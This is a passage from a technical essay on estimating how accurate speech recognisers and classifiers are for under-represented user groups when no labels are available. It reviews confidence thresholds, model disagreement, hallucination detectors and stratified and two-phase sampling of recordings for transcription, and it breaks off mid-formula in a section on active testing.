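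As *Read What You Hear* (2026) points out, a confidence score relies entirely on the model that may have made the mistake. Training a separate confidence model can help. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level was 47 points for words in Common Voice, and a confidence model trained on 20,000 recordings from the same collection reduced it to 12. To get a similar improvement for a particular dialect, an operator would probably need transcribed recordings of that dialect, which it doesn't have.

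### When recognisers agree on a mistake

When two recognisers disagree on more than spelling, at least one must be wrong, so their disagreement is another easily computed signal of errors. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) compared this signal with Whisper's own word probabilities on seven Russian lectures. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain could catch 35% of the errors, not counting omitted words, but disagreement was not reliably better than Whisper's probabilities.

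Agreement between models can be good evidence that a transcript is right. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted a transcript of a child's conversation only if two versions of Whisper produced the same text and GPT-5 found nothing odd in it. Of the accepted Dutch utterances, 2.6% contained an error, compared with 25% to 53% of all utterances. In English the figure was 2.0%.

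However, the method accepted only 40.5% of the Dutch utterances and 21.0% of the English ones. Lathouwers and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't recognise when a transcript of non-standard grammar is correct. If a speaker of African American English says "she call" and both recognisers write it correctly, GPT-5 may reject the sentence. An operator who tracked the share of accepted transcripts by group could mistake a dialect's grammar for recognition errors.

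Recognisers can also agree because they have learned the same mistake. Suppose two developers train on the same public recordings, which include few people who pronounce "pen" like "pin". Both recognisers may then write "pin" for such speakers. If the people who transcribed the training data changed "she call" to "she calls", both may learn to make that change too. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of words that the two recognisers get wrong, and s the share on which they make the same mistake. If they never make different mistakes on the same word,

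disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2s.

These invented figures show what can happen:

| | Well-represented variety | Under-represented dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Words each recogniser gets wrong | 6% | 20% |
| Words on which both make the same mistake | 1% | 17% |
| Words on which they disagree | 10% | 6% |

Judged by disagreement, the recognisers work better for the dialect, although they get more than three times as many of its words wrong.

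Real recognisers do reproduce the same wrong text. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied VoxPopuli, a well-known test set of European Parliament speeches, and found 1,113 places where the reference transcripts contradicted the audio. For example, the transcripts often leave out "thank you" when a speaker opens with "Thank you, Mr President". Of the 11 open recognisers tested, the six with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes, while the other five reproduced at most 10%.

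Lebryk and colleagues don't know how training produced this behaviour, and it was often weaker with synthetic voices modelled on new speakers in the same parliament. They studied mistakes in a test set rather than dialects, so their study can't show how often recognisers share errors on a dialect. It also provides evidence for comparing recognisers. To find mistakes in the reference transcripts, they looked for places where four recognisers from different developers all contradicted the transcript. In the part of the data that people had also corrected, 93% of the changes made this way matched the human corrections.

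An operator should therefore choose a second recogniser trained on different data if it can. *Svarah* (2023), which tested recognisers on Indian accents, found that the accents hardest for two commercial recognisers were often not the hardest for open models, perhaps because their training data differed. But the models generally did poorly for native speakers of Assamese, Bodo and Nepali, so even a varied set of recognisers may share weaknesses.

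### Fluent text that nobody said

Fluent hallucinations are especially hard to detect from the text alone. Whisper produced some from Indian-accented speech in Ginjala and colleagues' tests. Fe-WER may miss some fluent hallucinations too, since its underestimates often involved three or more inserted words in a row.

Much of the evidence that language models can judge speech recognition output comes from tests in which they could see the right answer. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, gave models a French reference transcript and two faulty versions, and asked which was closer. When all human annotators preferred the same version, GPT-4.1 chose it 94% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the version with the lower WER. Such comparisons are useful for deciding which errors matter most, but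 without the reference, a language model can only judge whether a sentence is plausible.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, measured how much difference the reference makes. They used 3,611 transcripts that Whisper large-v3 had produced from recordings of company earnings calls, of which human annotators had marked 24% as containing hallucinations. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hallucination (precision) with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (recall):

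| Detector | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of the text, such as length and predictability | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a list of Whisper's typical hallucinations | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Whisper's internal states | not needed | 62.1% |

The last detector uses numbers from Whisper's decoder, the part that generates text. As it transcribes, every layer of the decoder computes a long list of numbers for each piece of the transcript. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small network to read the sequence of these lists and predict whether annotators had marked the transcript. The middle layers were the most informative. A classifier that used only Whisper's built-in warning signs, such as low average probability and repetitive text, scored 23.6%.

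An F1 score of 62.1% is still low for deciding about individual transcripts. The detector caught 67% of the hallucinated transcripts in the test set, and 58% of its flags were correct. It would therefore flag about 115 transcripts for every 100 that contained a hallucination, with 67 of the flags correct. The two totals are fairly close only because missed hallucinations and false alarms partly cancel out, and the extent to which they do may vary by accent. Jasiński and colleagues compared results by the length of the recording and of the invented phrase, but not by accent. Recall was highest, at 75%, on recordings longer than eight seconds, so the detector may work less well on short voice commands.

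The method also requires access to the recogniser's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't normally have. They could instead track the number of characters per second of audio, because hallucinated transcripts often contain more text than anyone could have spoken in the time. This was the best single measure that needed no reference transcript, but it ranked a hallucinated transcript above one without hallucinations only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking for phrases repeated in a loop was no better than guessing, since only 18 of the 3,611 transcripts contained one.

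## Thresholded confidence and model disagreement: estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Word error rate is harder to estimate than most measures of performance, because a transcript can be partly right. Many machine-learning models are classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list, so each answer is either right or wrong. Voice services use them too, for example to decide whether a caller is making a complaint. Researchers have developed several general methods for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without labels. Some have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that can easily fail for a small group of users.

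### A threshold on confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence score, which Amazon's researchers used to search for groups that Alexa served badly. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this average usually makes a model look better than it is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) instead. The operator first uses labelled data to find a threshold t for which

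share of labelled items with s(x) < t = error rate on the labelled items,

where s(x) is the model's score for input x. The estimate for live data is then

estimated error rate = share of live items with s(x) < t.

The score can be either the model's confidence in its chosen answer or negative entropy, Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to answer j. Negative entropy is highest when the model puts all its probability on one answer.

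Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled items wrong. The operator sets the threshold so that 100 items fall below it, though they needn't be the same 100. In a subgroup of 200 live items, 30 fall below the threshold, so the estimated error rate is 15%. But the model is overconfident on this group, and the true error rate is 30%:

| | Labelled items | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 60 | 24 |
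| Below the threshold, right | 40 | 6 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 40 | 36 |
| Above the threshold, right | 860 | 134 |
| Estimated error rate | 10% | 15% |
| True error rate | 10% | 30% |

The method counts every item below the threshold as an error and every item above it as correct. It makes mistakes in both directions, and

estimated errors − true errors = right answers below t − wrong answers above t.

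Thresholded confidence estimates the number of errors by counting the items that fall below a confidence threshold. In the labelled data, 40 correct items fall below the threshold and 40 errors fall above it, so they cancel. In the subgroup, 6 correct items fall below it and 36 errors fall above it, so the estimate is 30 errors too low. Without labels, the operator can see only that 30 items in the subgroup fell below the threshold and 170 did not.

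The estimated error is at least higher for the subgroup than for the labelled data. If the model had been more overconfident and only 16 items had fallen below the threshold, the estimate would have been 8%, and the subgroup would have appeared better served than average.

### The original tests

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers that are now several generations old. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 6.0 points, even after the researchers recalibrated the model on labelled data. Across their tests, ATC's estimates were generally two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

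The most relevant tests for subgroups used four image collections known as BREEDS. A model learns a broad category from some of its subtypes and then has to recognise others. It might learn "dog" from some breeds, for example, and then see different ones. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points:

| Collection | Average confidence, familiar subtypes | Average confidence, new subtypes | ATC, familiar subtypes | ATC, new subtypes |
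|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

Both methods did worse on new subtypes in every collection. An estimate that is typically off by 18 points is of little use for judging a subgroup. Garg and colleagues describe such cases as a remaining weakness of their method.

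They also tried to correct a different confidence-based method by fitting a regression to labelled images of familiar subtypes. On new subtypes in Living-17, the correction reduced that method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's was 10.2 without correction. An operator with labels for some accents therefore can't assume that a correction learned from them will work for the others.

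Garg and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show that ATC can overestimate accuracy when live examples lie closer to the boundary between two classes than the labelled examples did. Something similar could happen in speech if a group pronounces two words more alike than the labelled speakers do.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

Without assumptions about the model or the kind of shift, no method can estimate accuracy reliably from unlabelled data. Garg and colleagues prove this, and a small invented example shows why. Software marks a phone call as a complaint whenever the caller is loud. In 100 labelled calls, it is wrong about 15 loud calls and 5 quiet ones, an error rate of 20%:

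| | Complaint | Not a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 45 | 15 |
| Quiet | 5 | 35 |

The next month, the share of loud calls rises from 60% to 84%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Covariate shift.** More callers are loud, but a loud call is as likely to be a complaint as before. The software is still wrong about a quarter of loud calls and an eighth of quiet ones, which makes 21 + 2 = 23 errors per 100 calls.
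- **Label shift.** Complaints have risen from 50% to 90% of calls, and people who complain are as loud as before. Of every 90 complaints 9 are quiet, and of every 10 other calls 3 are loud, which makes 12 errors per 100 calls.

Both explanations produce 84 loud calls and 16 quiet ones, so the operator can't tell from the unlabelled calls whether the error rate has risen to 23% or fallen to 12%. Collecting more of them would not help, because any estimator gives the same number in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

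Labelled data and live inputs determine a model's accuracy only if they also determine how likely each answer is for each live input. Those probabilities are enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best model for the task.

Importance weighting gets around the problem by assuming covariate shift. It gives more weight to labelled items that resemble live traffic:

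estimated error rate = average of [p_live(x) / p_labelled(x)] × error(x),

where the average runs over labelled items, p is how common inputs like x are in each set, and error(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the example, loud calls get a weight of 84/60 = 1.4 and quiet calls 16/40 = 0.4. The estimate is (15 × 1.4 + 5 × 0.4)/100 = 23%, which is correct under covariate shift and almost double the true rate under label shift.

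The labelled data must also contain every kind of input that occurs in live traffic. If it includes no recordings of some dialect, for example, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

### What an accent does to the assumption

For a subgroup A, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) writes the covariate-shift assumption as

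P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A),

where X is the input and Y the correct answer. In other words, once the input is known, group membership provides no further information about the answer. The paper uses the term "presentation shift" for cases where the same answer comes with different inputs in different groups. Accents fit this description well, since people say the same words with different sounds.

For most speakers of English, a clip that sounds like "pin" is the word "pin", but for someone who pronounces "pen" and "pin" alike it could be either, so the two sides of the equation differ. A recogniser trained mostly on speakers who distinguish the words will write "pin" with high confidence for both groups. If half of such clips from speakers who pronounce them alike are really "pen", half of those transcripts are wrong, but importance weighting, ATC and average confidence could all give an error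 rate close to zero. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the surrounding words often show which word was meant.

A longer recording may also reveal the speaker's accent through other sounds. The assumption could then hold, because the input contains information about group membership. But importance weighting would still need labelled recordings with that accent.

### Adding up probabilities

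Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated on live data. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer yes or no. Suppose a model gives five calls probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being complaints, and marks the first three as complaints. If the probabilities are right, we expect 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 real complaints among those three and 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 ordinary calls among the other two. The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6)/5 = 78%.

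From the same sums, estimated precision is 2.3/3, or 77%. The two unmarked calls contain an expected 0.4 complaints, so estimated recall is 2.3/2.7, or 85%. An operator mainly concerned about missed complaints would want estimated recall for each group.

Solozobov points out a circular problem with CBPE. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, calibration deteriorates too, and the method typically overestimates performance just when the operator most needs a reliable figure.

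In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) try to make such estimates more reliable when the inputs change. They recalibrate the probabilities on labelled data weighted to resemble live data, and they tested this on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models. They acknowledge that the method carries no guarantee if the correct answers for given inputs change, or if live inputs are unlike any in the labelled data.

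Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, count every input far from the training data as an error and use confidence only for the rest. This guards against overconfidence on an unfamiliar accent, but it could overstate a group's error rate if the model handles that accent well. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that the quality of the estimators they compared depended heavily on the case, so there may be no best choice among these methods.

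### Separate calibration for each answer

Calibration can also vary across the classes a model predicts. A model trained on imbalanced classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. Applying a single adjustment to all confidence scores can make average confidence match overall accuracy while leaving both kinds of prediction badly calibrated.

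Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues introduced MOVAL in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (October 2026). The tool makes a separate adjustment for each predicted class, which for ATC means a separate threshold. Over three image-classification tasks, separate thresholds reduced the average error of ATC's accuracy estimates from 4.4 to 3.5 points. Separate adjustments helped more with F1 scores, reducing the average error of the estimates across several methods from 21.3 to 14.0 points.

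MOVAL's "group-wise" metrics are for groups of predictions, such as all the images a model labels as one type of skin lesion, not groups of people. The tool is mainly for changes in equipment, such as a different scanner, and Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise making sure the labelled and live data come from similar regions and demographics. Subgroups of users often differ in region or demographics.

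An operator could borrow the idea and set a threshold t_g for each user group g, so that

share of the group's labelled items with s(x) < t_g = the group's error rate on those items.

In the first example, the right threshold for the subgroup would have 60 of its 200 items below it instead of 30. But finding that threshold requires labelled items from the subgroup, and using it on live traffic requires knowing which items belong to the subgroup.

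### New users or broken data

A shift in the inputs may come from a fault in the operator's own systems. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) studies a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Customers who listen less are more likely to cancel. If the recorded listening time drops, people may really be listening less, or a database fault may have recorded zero for people who listen every day. The recorded data look similar in both cases, but the risk of cancellation has risen only in the first.

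They simulated both changes and compared two estimates of the model's F1 score with simply assuming that nothing had changed. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in customers. The other method, optimal transport, matches live records to labelled ones and carries over their labels, so it treats the shift as a change in how the system records the same customers. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

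| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| A fault set half of the activity records to zero | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method worked well under the type of change it assumes, but did worse than no method under the other type. When both changes occurred together, neither method did better than assuming that nothing had changed.

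Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on old labelled data, for example by setting the same share of activity records to zero, and then weighting the result by features that the fault did not affect. When they simulated missing data in the streaming records, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting alone. But on a set of loan records with missing data, assuming that F1 had not changed gave slightly better estimates than their method. The method also requires logs that show which part of the system failed. In a 12-week simulation, it missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

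The original tests used only tabular data, but the idea suits speech well. If an operator discovers that a new compression setting is damaging calls from one region, it can apply the same setting to old recordings that already have transcripts and run the recogniser again. The old transcripts are still correct because compression doesn't change which words were spoken. With enough old recordings from a group, this would directly measure how much accuracy the group loses because of the setting. It would not detect a simultaneous change in who is calling.

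### Disagreement among models that fit the same data

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. Two models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different predictions on new inputs, because the data did not determine what those predictions should be. More disagreement is therefore a warning that live inputs have become unlike the training data.

Garg and colleagues tested a simple disagreement method, which trained a classifier twice with different random settings and used the rate at which the two versions disagreed as the estimated error rate. On a set of Amazon product reviews, the estimate was off by 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC. Disagreement may be more useful for raising an alarm than for estimating an error rate.

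*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces an alarm of this kind called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The researchers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average output gives the model's answer. Random draws from the range act as alternative models.
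2. **Calibrate.** They take a random batch of ordinary inputs, without labels, and calculate how often each alternative disagrees with the model's answers. They record the highest rate of disagreement, then repeat the process with many more batches.
3. **Deploy.** They do the same with each batch of live inputs, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is among the top α of the rates recorded during calibration.

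Suppose α is 10% and the top tenth of the calibration disagreement rates starts at 12%. A live batch whose highest rate is 17% would raise an alarm, but one whose highest rate is 9% would not. If live inputs resemble the calibration inputs, about one batch in ten will raise a false alarm.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew that a model's performance had fallen. With α at 10%, it detected the fall in these shares of batches:

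| Data | 10 items per batch | 20 items per batch | 50 items per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs of everyday objects | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

An older method, Detectron, had detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% with batches of 50, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune a model for each check. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart records in batches of 50.

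Another test of D3M used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When the model was trained on records from before 2018 and run on later ones, its performance hardly changed and D3M raised few false alarms. When it was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and patients of other ages were added, its performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change. The age experiment shows that D3M can detect a change in the mix of patients, but not whether it can detect worsening performance for patients who were there all along.

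To monitor one subgroup, an operator would have to give it its own batches. A group with 2% of traffic contributes an average of one item to a mixed batch of 50, far too few to affect the result. The operator should also calibrate on the group's own earlier inputs, because otherwise a group that has always been unusual would trigger constant alarms. Calibration requires no labels, so the operator only needs to know which inputs come from the group.

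D3M's mathematical guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. They also exclude some cases where performance does fall. If the alternative models already disagree as much on ordinary data as on live data, D3M detects the fall about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however large the batches are. The D3M paper recommends a more accurate base model as the remedy. A group that the model has always served badly may be especially hard to monitor, because disagreement on its inputs is high from the start.

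D3M would also raise no alarm if all the models made the same mistake, as speech recognisers trained on similar recordings may do.

### Checking calibration within a group

CBPE gives a valid estimate for a subgroup only if the model is calibrated within that subgroup. ATC does so only if correct predictions below the confidence threshold are as common in the subgroup as incorrect predictions above it. An operator needs labels from the subgroup itself to check either condition. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues likewise recommend a small labelled sample from the new setting when the shift may be severe.

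If the operator labelled 50 random items from the subgroup with a true error rate of 30%, it would find about 15 errors on average, whereas ATC predicts seven or eight. If each item came from a different person, the standard error of the measured rate would be about 6.5 percentage points. A sample of this size is usually enough to reveal a 15-point discrepancy, but not a three-point one.

A correct average is a weaker result than it may seem. Suppose that half of a group's recordings are quiet and half are noisy:

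| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet recordings | 85% | 95% |
| Noisy recordings | 85% | 75% |
| All recordings, half of them noisy | 85% | 85% |
| All recordings, four-fifths of them noisy | 85% | 79% |

The group passes the check while half of its recordings are noisy. If the share of noisy recordings later rises to four-fifths, accuracy falls by six points but average confidence doesn't change. The operator can guard against this by checking calibration separately for the conditions most likely to change, although each extra check needs its own labels.

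Once the operator has these labels, it can also measure the group's accuracy directly. The estimator is still useful between checks because it can assess every live item each day at almost no cost. But a new version of the model can change how confidence relates to accuracy, so the operator needs new labels from the group after every update.

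## Choosing which recordings to transcribe

An operator that needs new labels after every update has to decide which recordings to send to its transcribers. Suppose it has 100,000 utterances from one month and enough money to transcribe 1,000. A transcript is unusable, and counts as a failure, if more than half of its words are wrong. The speakers belong to three groups:

| Group | Share of traffic | Utterances | True failure rate |
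|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90,000 | 5% |
| B | 8% | 8,000 | 10% |
| C | 2% | 2,000 | 20% |

The overall failure rate is 5.7%. The operator knows which group each speaker belongs to but not the failure rates.

In a simple random sample, every utterance has the same chance of selection. Group C would supply about 20 of the 1,000 transcripts, and by luck it could easily supply 12 or 29. For a failure rate p measured on n independent transcripts, the 95% margin of error is

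margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 20 transcripts and a failure rate of 20%, the margin is 17.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate. The operator would need about 246 transcripts from group C to reduce the margin to 5 points. A simple random sample would need 12,300 transcripts to include that many.

### Dividing the budget between groups

Stratified sampling avoids this waste. The operator divides the utterances into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compare three rules for choosing the numbers:

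- **Proportional:** n_h = n × W_h
- **Equal:** n_h = n / H
- **Neyman:** n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

Here n is the total number of transcripts, n_h the number from group h, W_h the group's share of traffic and H the number of groups. S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the group, which for a failure rate is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). The Neyman rule gives more transcripts to large groups and to groups whose outcomes vary a lot, and it minimises the variance of the overall estimate, Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h.

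In the invented case, the rules give these margins, in percentage points:

| Allocation | A | B | C | Overall rate | C's rate | C's rate minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 80 | 20 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| Neyman | 860 | 105 | 35 | 1.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Compromise | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Neyman allocation is optimal only for estimating the overall rate, and here it barely improves even that estimate. Equal allocation is a good choice for estimating each group's own rate. Making n_h proportional to S_h, regardless of group size, gives the most precise estimate of the difference between two groups. Splitting the whole budget between A and C this way would mean 353 transcripts from A and 647 from C, with a margin of 3.8 points on the difference and no information about B.

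National surveys have the same problem when they must produce figures for a whole country and for each of its regions. Kalton, Brick and Lê warn in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that the best allocation for one purpose gives a poor sample for the other, but suggest that a compromise may serve both reasonably well. The compromise in the table adds only 0.2 points to the overall margin and cuts C's margin by more than two-thirds.

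Unless the allocation is proportional, the operator must weight the results to get the overall failure rate. Under equal allocation, each transcript from group A represents 270 utterances and each one from group C represents six, so the unweighted failure rate would be 11.7%, about twice the true figure.

To detect degradation, the operator has to compare two periods. Herron and colleagues' sample-size rule, adapted from speakers' error rates to failure rates, gives the number of transcripts needed from the group in each period:

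n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after, and the risks are again 5% and 20%. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in group C, the operator needs about 290 transcripts from the group each month. Equal allocation provides that many, while a simple random sample would need about 14,500 transcripts a month.

### Learning the spread within each group

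The Neyman rule requires every group's S_h, which depends on the failure rate the operator is trying to measure. Kumar and Raj suggest labeling a few items from each group as a pilot, estimating S_h from them, and allocating the remaining budget accordingly. They point out that a small pilot gives unreliable estimates, while a large one uses most of the budget on what is effectively equal allocation.

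A small pilot can badly distort the allocation. If the operator starts with ten transcripts from group A, there is a 60% chance that none is a failure. The estimated S_h would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more transcripts to group A, even though it has 90% of the traffic.

Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, guard against this by assuming that a group may vary more than it has so far. Before each new label, their algorithm adds a bonus to each group's estimated variance and picks the group where one more label would reduce the overall variance most. A group's bonus shrinks as its labels accumulate. They prove that the extra variance from not knowing S_h in advance shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the variance of the estimate shrinks as 1/n, so the extra variance is relatively small with enough labels. A fixed pilot achieves the same rate in theory if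 it takes a constant fraction of the budget.

### Several recordings from the same speaker

Because errors cluster by speaker, the margins so far are too narrow. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of utterances per speaker and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same speaker. With ten utterances per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Group C's 333 transcripts are then worth only about 119 independent ones, and the margin rises from 4.3 to 7.2 points.

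A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for difficult recordings. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, calculated intervals for a recogniser's WER of 10.1% on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, an audiobook collection. Treating utterances as independent gave an interval of 9.7% to 10.5%, while resampling whole speakers gave 8.4% to 12.2%. The second interval is over four times as wide, which means a design effect of about 19. With around 90 utterances per speaker, that implies a correlation of about 0.2. On the easier test set, resampling speakers only doubled the interval's width.

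Liu and Peng consider resampling whole speakers too cautious. When they treated a speaker's utterances as related only if the sentences had similar content, the interval was 8.8% to 11.7%. For comparing accents, the wider interval from resampling whole speakers is probably safer, because a speaker's accent affects everything they say.

The operator can avoid most of this loss by spreading its transcripts over more people, which costs nothing extra when the recordings already exist. If group C's 2,000 utterances come from 200 speakers, the operator can transcribe one or two from each speaker instead of ten from each of 33, which gives a margin of about 4.6 points. The operator needs an account number or some other way to tell speakers apart, but not their names.

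### When nobody knows who belongs to the group

*Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, a Statistics Canada publication, calls oversampling a small group fairly straightforward when the population list shows who belongs to the group, and a major challenge when it does not. An operator without group labels faces the harder case.

One solution is two-phase sampling, which Kalton and Anderson (1986) review in *Sampling Rare Populations*. In the first phase, researchers screen a large sample with a cheap, imperfect test. In the second, they give an expensive, accurate test to a smaller sample, oversampling the people the first test flagged. One team used a household questionnaire to find people in a rural American county who might have a neurological disorder, then sent them to a neurologist.

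For speech, an accent classifier can do the screening. Suppose it flags 80% of group C's utterances and 5% of everyone else's, like the classifier in the earlier invented example:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group C | 1,600 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 4,900 | 93,100 |

Transcribers then work on a sample from each column and note whether the speaker belongs to group C. The operator knows each recording's chance of selection, πᵢ, because it set the sampling rates itself. Its estimate is

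group C's failure rate = Σ (failureᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ),

where both sums run over the transcribed utterances from group C, and failureᵢ is 1 for an unusable transcript and 0 otherwise.

If every transcript costs the same, Kalton and Anderson's formula for the best ratio between the two sampling rates is √(P₁/P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are group C's shares of the flagged and unflagged utterances. These shares are 24.6% and 0.43%, so the operator should sample flagged utterances at 7.6 times the rate of the others. The operator would then transcribe 345 flagged utterances and 655 unflagged ones, which reduces the margin for group C from 17.5 points to about 11.6.

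This gain is modest for a classifier that looks quite good, because it missed 400 utterances, a fifth of group C. The 655 unflagged transcripts will include only about three of them, and each counts for as much as 7.6 flagged ones, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those few happen to be failures.

Kalton and Anderson conclude that oversampling is worthwhile only if the flagged stratum has a high concentration of group members and also contains most of the group. In the example, catching more of the group helps more than reducing false alarms. A classifier that caught 95% of group C would reduce the margin to 8.2 points, while one that raised half as many false alarms would reduce it only to 10.8. An operator can often improve coverage by lowering the classifier's threshold and accepting more false alarms. Researchers screening children for deafness did this by using a lower hearing-loss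 cut-off at home than in the laboratory.

The screening must also be much cheaper than the second phase. Kalton and Anderson cite advice that the ratio of second-phase cost to screening cost should be at least 6 to 1, and preferably 40 to 1 or more. Software that labels an accent in a fraction of a second easily meets that condition.

Transcribing only flagged utterances would measure the failure rate only for the members of group C whom the classifier flags. A thousand flagged utterances would include about 246 from group C, which gives a margin of error of 5 points. But if the recogniser failed on 15% of group C's flagged utterances and 40% of its unflagged ones, the true rate would be 20% and the operator would report 15%. An update that harmed only the unflagged speakers would leave the reported figure unchanged.

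### Strata based on likely errors

An operator can stratify recordings by how likely the model is to be wrong about them, using confidence or another proxy, as well as by groups of people. If the model is right about nearly every recording in one stratum and wrong about nearly every recording in another, a few labels from each are enough to estimate the overall error rate.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested this on an image classifier across many tasks. They predicted the chance that each answer was right and used k-means to sort the images into ten strata by that prediction. They measured efficiency by the average squared error of the accuracy estimate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling, so it needed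 about a tenth as many labels. It was about five times as efficient on a set of car photographs and no better on a set of video game frames. Predictions from a larger, more accurate model produced better strata than the tested model's own confidence.

Neyman allocation sometimes did better than proportional allocation, but sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. It relied on predictions of the variation within each stratum, which could be wrong. On one dataset, it took too few labels from the highest-confidence stratum, where the model's accuracy still varied considerably. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated. They also warn that gains may be small on data unlike the training data.

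Their warning applies directly to a group on which the recogniser is overconfident. Suppose group C's utterances divide equally between high and low confidence, and the operator has 333 transcripts to allocate:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure rate | 1% | 30% |
| True failure rate | 15% | 25% |
| Transcripts under Neyman allocation | 59 | 274 |

The margin of error for the group is 5.2 points, compared with 4.3 if the operator had chosen recordings at random instead of by confidence. The estimate is still unbiased because the operator weights the two halves equally, but it is less precise because the operator mainly transcribed recordings where it expected errors.

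### Active testing

Stratified sampling gives every item in a stratum the same chance of being chosen for labeling, while *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) sets the chance for each item separately. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each item, and a program picks items at random with chances proportional to that prediction. After each label, the program can retrain the surrogate and update the chances.

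A sample chosen this way contains too many errors, so a simple average would make the model look worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues correct for this with weights:

estimated loss = (1/M) × Σ vₘ × lossₘ,

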